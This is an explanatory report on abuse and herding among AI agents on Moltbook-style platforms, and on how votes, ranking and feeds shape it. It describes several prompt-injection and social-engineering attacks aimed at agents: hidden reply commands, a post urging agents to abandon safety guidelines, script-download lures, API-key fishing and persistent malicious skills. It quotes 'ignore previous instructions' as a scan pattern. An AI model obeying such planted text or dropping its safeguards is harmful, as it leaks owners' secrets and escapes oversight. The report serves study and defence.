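# How platform design shapes manipulation and adversarial behaviour among AI agents

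## Platforms for AI agents and the abuse found on them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, and often with a memory, so that it can look things up, write files, send messages and post by itself. An agent platform is a forum, market or message board on which most of the participants are such agents. The best known is Moltbook, a forum that Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026 and that Meta bought six weeks later. Within days of the launch, accounts on it were running scams, flooding the feed and planting instructions for other agents to follow. Moltbook took its votes, threads and scores from human forums. Many studies have shown that these features can reduce or increase abuse among people, but they may not affect language models in the same way.

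De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, describe a site that works like Reddit. Agents post in submolts, which are communities for a single topic, such as m/gaming. Other agents can vote a post up or down, comment on it, and reply to comments, so discussions branch like a tree. The votes give each post a score, and the feed can rank posts by that score. Votes on an account's posts and comments also count towards its karma, a running total. Agents can subscribe to submolts and follow one another. Humans can read the site but officially may not post.

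An agent joins by sending the site a single request, with no login. A human owner is then supposed to claim it by confirming an email address and posting on X. In June 2026, the site's own counter showed 2.9 million registered agents, but owners had verified only about 207,000 of them. Even fewer accounts post or comment. Up to October 6, 2026, De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 accounts. Much of that activity dates from the launch, when about 124,000 accounts were active in the busiest week. The weekly count has since fallen by more than a factor of ten, though the site still receives around 10,000 posts a day.

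### How an OpenClaw agent comes to post

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that stays switched on in the background of its owner's computer and does errands there through messaging apps. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, set out how such a program ends up on a forum:

1. The owner installs the Moltbook "skill". A skill is a text file that explains in ordinary language how to do something, in this case how to read, post and vote on the site.
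2. That file, skill.md, includes a request to add an entry to the agent's own list of recurring jobs. OpenClaw works through this list on a timer, the heartbeat, which fires every 30 minutes by default.
3. The new entry has the agent check whether 30 minutes have passed since its last visit. If so, it fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server, follows it, and notes the time.
4. The agent goes down the fetched checklist. It looks at the feed, perhaps comments, perhaps posts, and then does nothing more on the site until the next beat.

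The interval was about four hours in the first days, and Moltbook shortened it on February 5. A later file, rules.md, added limits on what accounts may do.

The checklist that directs an agent's visits is stored on a server the owner doesn't control. The owner agrees once, when installing the skill, and Moltbook can then change what tens of thousands of agents do by editing one file. The agents get no payment, token or other reward. They take part because the instruction is in their context window (the text a model works from), and language models tend to follow instructions they find there.

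Owners still shape much of their agents' behaviour through files they write or fill in, which they can use to set up an agent that writes poetry or one that posts spam. The classification study in 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists these files: SOUL.md for personality and beliefs, HEARTBEAT.md for routine, and MEMORY.md for what should last from one session to the next.

Everything other agents post enters the same context window as the checklist and the owner's files. This matters more because many agents also handle their owners' email, calendars and files. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, summarises what the security researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send messages out. An agent with all three can leak its owner's secrets after reading a single malicious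 post.

### What counts as abuse

Adversarial behaviour here means acts meant to exploit other participants or the platform. The kind most particular to agents is prompt injection, text written so that an agent reading it treats it as an instruction. Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook* that a planted instruction can spread through a forum of agents because one agent's output is the next agent's input. In a mild example from the submolt m/security, a post presented as security research contained hidden text asking any agent that read it to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and its username. The replies do no damage themselves, but they show whoever wrote the post which agents follow instructions from strangers.

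Social engineering gets an agent to act through persuasion or framing, without a technical trick. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post entitled "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", which urged agents to abandon their safety guidelines and presented this as philosophy. Social engineering is hard to separate from prompt injection because both attacks consist of words that a model acts on. The usual distinction is that injected text is disguised as a command from someone entitled to give one, while social engineering uses argument, flattery or fear.

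The attackers behind the posts that 10a Labs collected had several aims. Some wanted API keys, which programs use like passwords to identify themselves to paid services; one post asked other agents what their secret keys were, in the tone of a joke about careless owners. Another invited agents to join a "hospital" by running a single command, which would have downloaded a script from a bare IP address and run it on the owner's machine. A third offered a new skill and wrote the file into the folder from which OpenClaw loads skills, so that its contents would still be there in later sessions. A fourth advertised free access to an expensive model through an outside server, whose operator could have read every prompt.

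Other kinds of abuse are also familiar from ordinary forums. Fraud mostly involves fake trading signals and cryptocurrency links. In one case of vote manipulation, an agent published working code that exploited a flaw in Moltbook's voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Some operators run Sybil accounts, which are many accounts presented as independent participants. Flooding also occurs, as on January 31, when an account named Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, offering karma in exchange for karma.

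### How much of it there is

Three groups have tried to measure the abuse across the whole site, and their estimates range from about 4% of content to more than a quarter.

The low figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched the first nine days of posts and comments with a pattern matcher, a program that flags text containing listed phrases. It flagged 15,915 items as attacks. They put this at about 4% of all content, although dividing by their totals for posts and comments gives 3.3%. Of the flagged items, 61.5% were "API injection", 31.9% social engineering and 3.7% prompt injection.

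That breakdown is hard to interpret. The paper gives examples of four attack types but not of API injection, by far the largest, so it is hard to know what that category contains. Its example of prompt injection is code for sending 50 votes at once, which most people would call vote manipulation. Also, 3.7% of 15,915 is about 590 items, whereas a separate scan in the same paper, for leaked secrets and manipulation attempts, found 5,105 matches for wording such as "ignore previous instructions". The two scans used different patterns, and neither distinguishes agents that use such a phrase from agents that warn others about it. Zhang and colleagues caution that keyword methods may overcount or undercount. The finding that social engineering far outnumbers prompt injection could be right, but it depends heavily on the choice of phrases. Tran cites another assessment, which flagged 506 prompt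 injections in the first 72 hours and traced most of them to a single actor.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, at the University of Passau, got much higher numbers with a different method. They started from 44,376 posts that two human experts had labelled. A second model turned each post into a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together, and the team computed 20 typical points, or centroids, for each label. They then gave each of the other posts and comments, about 2.5 million in total, the label of its nearest centroid. This method classified 17.3% of items as manipulative, 7.2% as malicious and 3.1% as toxic.

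A nearest-centroid rule gives every text a label, however poor the fit, and it can mistake a post about scams for a scam because the two lie close together. The results show signs of this. The rule labelled only 0.22% of political items safe, or about 17 of 7,642, which is very hard to believe. It also labelled nearly half of the economics items malicious, though some of those labels will be correct, given how much cryptocurrency fraud the site attracted.

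10a Labs had a language model label 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days, checked a sample of about 400 by hand, and had a cybersecurity specialist review the posts flagged as malicious. 10a Labs found that 18.28% of the posts were harmful in some way, and most of those were manipulative.

| Study | Material | How it labelled | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 9 days | matching of listed phrases | attacks 3–4% |
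| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments, filtered from 40 days | nearest centroid | manipulative 17.3%, malicious 7.2%, toxic 3.1% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 17 days | language model, with expert review of malicious posts | manipulative 12.88%, malicious 1.48%, toxic 3.7% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost five times the share of malicious items that 10a Labs did, although the two studies define their categories in nearly the same words. Part of the gap comes from method and part from material, because 10a Labs left out comments. Spam can greatly inflate comment totals. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots had flooded 33,578 posts, under 1% of the total, and that these posts held about 10 million comments, half of all the comments they had stored. Crawlers also differ in how many comments they fetch. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues,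 2026) has 2.2 million comments from the first twelve days, while another dataset covering fourteen days has 447,043. Such differences in what is collected can change a share "of all content" several-fold, even before any items are classified. The share also depends on the period covered. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the attack rate reached 20% on the second day and then settled near 4%.

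The 1.48% figure is probably the most reliable of these because a specialist reviewed what the model had flagged, though it leaves out attacks the model missed. It also covers very different kinds of content: the second-largest cluster consists of predictions by two accounts that civilisation will collapse, which are much less serious than attempts to steal passwords. The shares of manipulative content are the least reliable, because both studies count anti-human rhetoric and appeals to fear as manipulation. On a forum full of agents playing at revolution, that will include a lot of role-play, and 10a Labs concedes that the category may be too broad. All three studies counted what agents were exposed to, which doesn't show how often agents followed the instructions in malicious posts.

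### Who is behind the accounts

These figures are weak evidence of how AI agents behave when left to themselves, mainly because nobody knows how much of the activity on Moltbook comes from agents acting without human direction.

The cloud security firm Wiz found that the 1.5 million accounts registered by early February belonged to about 17,000 people. Nolan reports that the site had no check to tell an AI from a script, and that a Wiz researcher said he could register a million agents in minutes. The site's main database was also open to anyone who found a key in its web code, which would have let an outsider post as any agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead concluded that there were no bot farms, because 99.99% of the 106,916 agent-linked X accounts they examined had exactly one agent each. But 71% of those X accounts had no profile text or picture, and one person could have created many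 throwaway accounts, each linked to a single agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents running automatically from those steered by humans. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, and a person prompting it at will should make those intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Perfectly even posting would score 0. Li counted scores under 0.5 as autonomous and scores over 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with five or more posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

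An accident gave Li a way to check this. After the database leak, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key, so that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. If irregular accounts have people hovering over them, those accounts should come back first, and they did: 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, against 36.9% overall. (That baseline doesn't match the 54.8%, so it presumably covers a different set of accounts.)

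The check is clever, but scripts can also produce irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts still active near the end of their crawl and found that 99 were irregular. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person, so it must be a script firing in bursts. The study measured posts and comments together, while Li used only posts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, it seems safer to read the 54.8% as "not following the heartbeat" than as "a human typed this". Li's result on the famous posts holds up better. None of the six viral themes, which included agents claiming consciousness and founding a religion, started with a clearly autonomous account.

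The timing of activity on the site also suggests human involvement. Activity peaks during North American and European business hours, which Brach and colleagues take as a sign that operators trigger most of the posting. Some of this pattern probably arises because OpenClaw runs on the owner's own machine, and a laptop that is asleep at night can't post. De Marzo and colleagues grant that nobody can verify the agents' autonomy, but argue that the volume of activity makes it implausible that people steer each interaction. Their argument is persuasive for the bulk of the comments, but much less so for the few posts that drew attention.

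Most agents are also active only briefly. Of the 53,809 accounts with at least five actions in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, 92.7% had gone silent more than two days before the 40-day crawl ended. The researchers interpret this as waves of disposable agents. But the largest group of dropouts was last active around February 1 and 2, when Moltbook went offline and cancelled every key, so a fair number may have stopped simply because their owners never logged them back in. Whatever the cause, researchers can learn little from such short-lived accounts about habits, grudges or reputations that take months to form.

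10a Labs argues that who wrote a malicious post matters little for security, since the post is equally dangerous either way. That is right, but authorship matters a great deal for understanding how a platform's design affects agents. Suppose accounts post more inflammatory material after such material earns karma. If the models made that adjustment themselves, it is a finding about agents, but if owners watched the scores and rewrote the prompts, it only confirms what is already known about people. Researchers can seldom distinguish these cases from Moltbook's records, so much of the evidence has to come from controlled experiments, where they know which model acted and on what instructions.

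### When a finding about people should carry over

Research on human platforms is much richer than research on agents and is worth using, but some of its findings may not apply to agents. Design features rely on assumptions about the people who use them. Ranking matters because people have limited attention and rarely read to the bottom. Bans deter people because a good account takes time to build. Public disapproval works on people who feel shame or want to belong, and ratings work where somebody remembers them. A finding should transfer only where agents meet the assumption behind it, which can vary by feature and by agent.

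Attention appears to be scarce on Moltbook, even though agents could in principle read everything. An agent on a heartbeat looks at a feed and moves on. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments on a Moltbook post falls roughly in proportion to the post's age. Earlier work found the same pattern on Twitter, although the two may have different causes.

It is less clear how much the agents remember. OpenClaw provides a memory file, yet Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents on Moltbook barely adapted to the partners they interacted with and that the site lacked a shared social memory. If this is true of agents generally, a bad reputation will hurt an agent only where the platform stores it and shows it to other agents when they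 choose whom to deal with. This limit would come from how these agents were set up, and a builder could change it.

A ban threatens a person who has spent years building a reputation, but it should hardly deter an operator who can register a million agents in minutes, unless the platform first makes accounts expensive.

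## Visible votes and ranking: how they steer what agents choose

Votes on a forum reward authors (covered in the next section) and also guide later readers, because they affect a post's score and its place in the feed. Honest votes save readers time. But votes can also cause herding, in which readers copy earlier choices more than their own judgement would support. Where herding is strong, someone promoting a scam or a planted instruction may need only a few early votes, because honest readers will add the rest.

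### What visible votes do to people

The best-known test is the Music Lab experiment. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each of two runs, one group saw only the songs, while eight other groups, called "worlds", also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world offered the same songs and started with no downloads, so song quality alone could not explain differences in which songs succeeded. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest varied widely between worlds. Success was most unequal and least predictable in the second run, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them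 over a grid.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) then inverted the popularity counts in an experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing ones eventually recovered. Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the original data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found that downloads moved closer to people's independent tastes as choices accumulated.

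A single vote can change how later users rate a comment. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave comments on a social news site one random vote up or down. A false upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect because other users countered them with upvotes. Taylor (2013) notes in his summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that this creates path dependence, where a comment's score depends partly on who happened to vote first.

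People follow visible approval, but they also keep comparing it with their own taste, which limits how much false early approval can sway them. It matters for agent platforms whether language models do the same.

### The song experiment repeated with agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, recreated the Music Lab experiment with language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that none could have been in any model's training data, and showed the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. These are agents only in a limited sense, since each acts once and has no tools or memory.

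An agent's turn has two steps. It sees all 48 titles and must pick exactly four. It then reads the lyrics of those four and answers yes or no to whether it would recommend each song. Every yes adds one to that song's count before the next agent takes its turn. There were three conditions:

- Independent: 1,440 agents see the titles in random order, without counts.
- Weak influence: in each of eight worlds, 720 agents see the current counts, with the titles in a fresh random order for every agent.
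- Strong influence: in each of eight more worlds, 720 agents see the counts with the most recommended titles at the top, and the prompt explains this order.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across the 13 models. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The analysis starts from each song's market share, the fraction of all recommendations in a world that went to it:

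p(i) = r(i) / R

Here r(i) is the number of recommendations for song i, and R is the total for all songs in that world. A song's share in the independent world, written q(i) below, serves as the measure of its intrinsic appeal to that model.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a world with visible counts has moved from that baseline:

D = Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

The sum runs over all songs, and D is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. (The researchers add half a recommendation to every song first, to avoid dividing by zero.)

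Unpredictability measures how much parallel worlds differ from one another. For each song, it takes the gap in market share between two worlds, averages this over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds, and then averages over the songs:

u(i) = average of | pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i) | over all pairs of worlds j and k

U = average of u(i) over all songs

A small example shows why both measures are needed. Suppose there are three songs and 100 recommendations in each world.

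| | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Influence world 1 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Influence world 2 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

With natural logarithms and no smoothing, the divergence of world 1 is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.34. For world 2 it is about 0.20. The gaps between the two worlds are 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so unpredictability is 0.4. If world 2 had matched world 1 exactly, both would have a divergence of 0.34 but unpredictability would be zero, because agents would have departed from their independent judgement in the same way in both worlds.

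### How strongly agents herded

All 13 models moved away from their independent choices when counts were visible. Their mean divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

The ratio is smaller under strong influence because people's herding increased more than agents' did. Sorting the list by popularity raised the agents' mean divergence by about 65%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the one exception, and on the same figures it must have raised people's nearly fourfold. People depend heavily on the order of a list, while agents responded strongly to the popularity numbers alone.

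The gap in unpredictability is smaller. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people in both conditions, while reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's final success: its appeal in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents in its own world. The figures below are correlations, where 1 is perfect prediction.

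| | Independent appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

When people saw counts on a shuffled page, a song's appeal predicted its success much better than the first 30 visitors' choices did. Among agents, the first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor for 12 of 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Under strong influence, its first 30 agents' choices predicted later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' appeal barely predicted them (0.118).

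Later agents also did not reliably correct early mistakes. The researchers used van de Rijt's method, splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checking which agreed better with the independent ranking. Human choices moved closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Under weak influence, for instance, their correlation with it rose from 0.633 to 0.773. Among agents, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. Each world stopped at 720 agents, so a cascade might still correct itself over a longer run.

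Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random, left the herding as strong as before in the non-reasoning models.

### Abler models herded less

The researchers compared divergence with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmarks in coding, science and agentic tasks. Under strong influence the rank correlation was −0.851, where −1 would mean that divergence always fell as scores rose. Under weak influence it was −0.551, just short of statistical significance. Under strong influence, Gemma 3 4B (score 1) diverged more than eight times as much as people did, while GPT-5 (score 35) came close to the human level.

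The reasoning models averaged 32.0 on the index and the others 11.4, so it is hard to tell whether general ability or written reasoning is responsible. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models that scored 19, but of the two, only DeepSeek-R1 diverged less than every non-reasoning model under strong influence. Neither the index score nor being a reasoning model therefore fully explains how much a model diverges.

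Newer models will probably herd less on a task this simple. The researchers expect this too, but add that harder tasks, incentives or social pressure could increase herding. A forum's population also depends on which models owners choose to run. An agent that wakes every half hour costs money each time, so some owners will pick small, cheap models, which herded the most in this experiment.

### How far the human comparison holds

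Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data from Music Lab as a qualitative benchmark, and say that a matched experiment with people is needed before anyone can attribute the difference to the agents themselves. People in Music Lab listened to songs, while the agents read lyrics. People downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents recommended them to others, and popularity might seem more relevant when recommending. People sampled as many songs as they liked (between three and four on average), but the agents had to pick four. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and the agents saw a list.

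The choice of measure may add to the gap. Even without counts, the models' recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were, which left more songs with almost no independent support. KL divergence grows quickly when such a song becomes popular, and this may be part of why the gap looks so much larger in divergence than in unpredictability. The figure of nine times is therefore a poor guide to how much more agents herd in general. The comparison within each model is much firmer, because the songs, personas and instructions were the same and only the counts and the order changed.

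### When position matters more than the count

Another experiment, described in *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), came to almost the opposite conclusion. It used a small simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook. Agents browsed 48 items, reshuffled for every visit, and decided which to endorse. In some runs they saw no likes, in others they saw likes from earlier agents, and in others they saw likes the researchers had planted.

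Agents chose almost only from the first few items in the feed. They almost never chose items far down, even those with a great many likes. Among the first few, having any likes made agents more likely to endorse an item, but having more likes made no systematic difference. Pierucci and colleagues infer a two-stage process in which position determines which items an agent considers and visible likes then help it choose among them.

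These results deserve less weight than those from the song experiment. *Agentic Microphysics* mainly proposes a way to study groups of agents. Its summary of the experiment behind these results is about a page long and omits the names of the models and the size of the effects. The full study is an unpublished manuscript from the same research group.

A separate simulation supports the finding on position. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real posts from Twitter/X. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small non-reasoning model. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of all likes, comments, reposts and follows went to the first three posts. When the researchers inserted two news posts at random places, agents engaged with news about 0.23 times per visit. Inserting four raised this to 0.36,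 while putting the two posts in first and third place raised it to 1.62.

In the song experiment, by contrast, most models picked titles almost evenly from all parts of a shuffled list. GPT-4o mini was one of two exceptions, but its preference for early titles was modest. Since the same model behaved so differently in the two studies, the task must matter as well as the model. The song task required agents to choose four titles from a short list of 48, whereas the feed was a long text of 40 full posts, and agents could respond to the first few and stop. Language models are known to use long inputs unevenly. Li, Wertz and colleagues point out that their agents received the whole feed as one prompt, so a post's rank on the page was also its place in the model's input, and it isn't yet known which of the two produced the effect.

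Theory also suggests that the breadth of agents' attention matters. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models how much each agent influences the others and shows, for a simplified version of the model, that narrow attention causes herding. The group's opinion then rests on a limited number of effectively independent judgements, however many agents join. With wide attention, a large group can pool what its members know, but only if influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of connections. A forum where a few posts reach everyone rarely meets these conditions.

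The studies' results also differ on whether the size of the count matters. If agents noticed only whether a song had any recommendations, the advantage of the early leaders should have faded as more songs received their first one. Instead, divergence under weak influence persisted, so the size of the count probably did matter in the song task. This is likely because the agents could compare all 48 counts at once, whereas in the feed they seem to have considered only a handful of items.

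Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, found that popularity influences agents more in some settings than in others. They ran 558 agents on the small model Qwen-8B in a copy of the Chinese microblog Sina Weibo, with feeds of about 7 to 33 posts. Agents were much more likely to respond to popular posts, and less likely to respond to any given post when the feed was long. In runs where the prompt described reposting as what users typically do, agents relied much more on popularity when feeds were long. This suggests that a platform could accidentally strengthen herding with a line in its instruction file.

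The study can't show how much of the link with popularity is herding, because the researchers did not assign like counts at random. A post that agents like for its content will keep attracting likes even if no agent looks at the count.

### Visible tallies when there is a right answer

The music experiment had no correct song to recommend, so agents lost nothing by following the crowd. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested voting on questions with known answers. Four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) worked together on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and the answer with the most votes became the group's choice. A new proposal cancelled all earlier votes and made every model reconsider.

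The answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time when agents could see the tally and 54.1% when they could not, a difference of about 27 wins on a set of 198 questions. The effect was strongest when that answer came from GPT-5, whose success rate rose from 40% to 80%. In the logs, some agents justified their vote by noting that an answer "has already received the majority of votes".

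The visible tally also showed which agent had voted for what, and why. Some of the increase may therefore come from good arguments, which agents ought to follow. And with only four voters, one vote is a much larger share of the total than it would be on a forum. Tian and colleagues report that visible tallies led to faster agreement and sometimes to premature agreement, though they do not say how many more wrong answers resulted. (They also tested what happens when agents know which model wrote each answer, a question for the section on identity.)

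### Is the herding an artefact of the prompt?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a serious objection to this kind of research. It reviews 576 simulations with language models and argues that many "emergent" group behaviours come from how researchers set up the task. PIMMUR stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, remember earlier rounds, and not know what is being studied. Researchers should not steer the agents, and they should base claims about human society on data about humans.

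One of its case studies repeats an earlier herding experiment, in which an agent answered a multiple-choice question and then read how many other agents had chosen each option. In the new version, the agent talked with peers that the researchers had told to favour a particular answer, and had to work out the group's view from the conversation. The test used GPT-4o mini and 2,152 questions. Agents switched to the favoured answer less often after a conversation than after reading the counts, and in some configurations the herding disappeared.

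The overall difference was moderate, with an odds ratio of 1.54. For example, if 40% of agents switched in one version, about 30% would switch in the other. This difference is too small to support the paper's conclusion that the original herding was probably an artefact.

The song experiment avoids much of this criticism. Its agents had different personas, and the prompt did not tell them to follow others. The counts came from earlier agents' choices, and influence through a shared environment qualifies as real interaction under the PIMMUR rules. But the design fails the memory requirement because each agent acted only once.

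It is harder to judge whether the models' awareness of the experiment affected the results. Music Lab is famous, and a model may recognise it and act out the expected result. When the reviewers showed six recent models the instructions from the simulations in their audit, the models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases, up from 50.8% in a smaller pilot with older models. If recognition caused the herding, more capable models should herd more, but Hashemi and colleagues found that they herded less. However, a capable model could also recognise the experiment, decide that independence is the admirable response, and herd less than it would on a real forum. The link between ability and resistance might then be partly an artefact of recognition. Nobody has yet checked which of the tested models recognised the song task.

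The objection matters less for platform design than for social science. The review addresses claims that agents behave like people, and it explicitly exempts studies of how a group of machines behaves. On a site like Moltbook, a displayed score is what an agent actually reads, even if a count in the prompt may be a poor stand-in for social life. The repeated experiment can also be taken as evidence for hiding the totals, since agents herded less when they couldn't see them.

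### What a manipulator gains

In the song experiment, the first 30 agents made up about 4% of each world, and later agents largely reproduced their ranking. The researchers planted no votes, and the early choices differed between worlds only by chance. If a lead that arises by chance can grow, one created with planted votes should too, so a manipulator would gain most by voting within minutes of posting, before honest votes arrive.

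The number of votes needed to steer agents depends on whether the platform uses votes to rank posts. If the feed result is right, the first visible vote has far more influence than the next 49 when votes don't affect the order. Where the feed ranks posts by score, as Moltbook's can, extra votes also move a post higher. The code that one agent published there for casting 50 votes at once would then be much more effective.

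An attacker may gain the most from controlling where a post ranks. In the simulation by Li, Wertz and colleagues, a post in first place received the same engagement whether or not it was news. Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker who can influence the ranking could direct the attention of many agents at once, without persuasive content or large numbers of likes. However, an agent that likes or opens a malicious post won't necessarily follow the instructions in it.

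The effect might also outlast the manipulation. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told agents what everyone else in a group of 50 believed and asked them to choose between two opinions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all choices fitted one formula:

P = ½ × [ tanh( β × (m + h) ) + 1 ]

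P is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion. The balance of the group, m, runs from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). The model's own leaning is h, and β is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority. For example, if β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, that falls to 8%, even though h has not changed. A group can therefore get stuck on an opinion its members would not choose on their own.

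The researchers then added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In one case, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, and the group kept its new opinion after they had left. On a question about renewable energy, where the model already leaned strongly one way, even 225 stubborn agents could not produce a lasting change. Thirty-five is a large number relative to a group of 50, although the paper refers to small numbers of adversarial agents. But one person could easily add that many on a forum that lets them register thousands of accounts.

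### What hiding counts or shuffling the order would change

Hiding the counts removes the signal. In the song experiment, agents without counts produced almost the same ranking each time. But readers would also lose the useful information that honest votes carry. A platform could instead hide the tally from each agent until it has voted, so that every vote at least starts as a separate judgement.

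If a platform hides vote counts but still sorts by them, early votes can still determine what agents read. None of these experiments tested this. In the song experiment, the sorted list always showed the counts.

Shuffling the order separately for each agent keeps their attention from falling on the same post, because even if each one looks only at the top of its feed, the posts there differ. When counts stayed visible, shuffling removed most of the divergence found with the sorted list among people, but only about 40% among agents, because the agents still reacted to the counts.

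One compromise is to add randomness to the ranking. The simulation in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) ranks posts with a formula adapted from Reddit's, in which each tenfold increase in net votes adds one point and newer posts score higher. It then adds a separate random amount for every agent and post, to stop all agents from herding on one dominant post. With this addition, a post with 50 votes ranks above a post of the same age with one vote only about 58% of the time, rather than always, and even a post with 1,000 votes does so only about 65% of the time. Both fake and honest votes would have little effect on such a feed, so a platform would have to choose how much of its readers' judgement to give up.

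Letting agents read more before they choose also helps. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent examine 12 songs instead of four, mean divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and divergence fell in every model. The drawback is that agents must process more text on each visit.

Visible approval attracts more approval among agents, as it does among people, and the effect is often stronger in agents. On the news site in 2013, people also corrected false downvotes on comments. The agent experiments on counts and feeds gave agents no way to vote anything down, so it remains untested whether agents would rescue a good post or a scam warning that someone had unfairly buried.

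## Votes as rewards: what they encourage agents to post

Authors can also see from votes how much readers liked their posts. On a human forum, someone whose angry post earns hundreds of points may write more angry posts. If agents respond in the same way, they could gradually learn to post whatever other agents upvote, including scams and calls to ignore safety rules. But the model inside an agent normally doesn't learn from use, so votes might have no effect on what it writes.

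### What votes do to human authors

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites, including CNN and Breitbart. Because better writers tend to get better votes, the researchers needed to control for quality. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used that prediction as a measure of quality. They then paired authors whose comments had almost the same predicted quality, but where readers had liked one comment and disliked the other. The pairs, 35,640 of them from CNN, also matched on comment length, number of past posts and past approval.

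Over their next three comments, authors whom readers had disliked wrote worse than before and posted about 30% more often. They also downvoted other people more in the following week. Authors whom readers had liked posted about 20% more often, with no consistent change in quality. According to the paper's abstract, praise does not make authors write more, which doesn't fit the 20% increase. Authors who got no feedback posted about 15% less often, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that ignoring bad posts might work better than punishing them.

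The drop in quality was small, and the text model predicted votes only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22. Comments counted as "disliked" if they were in the bottom quarter by share of upvotes, which on Breitbart could include a comment that 95% of voters approved of.

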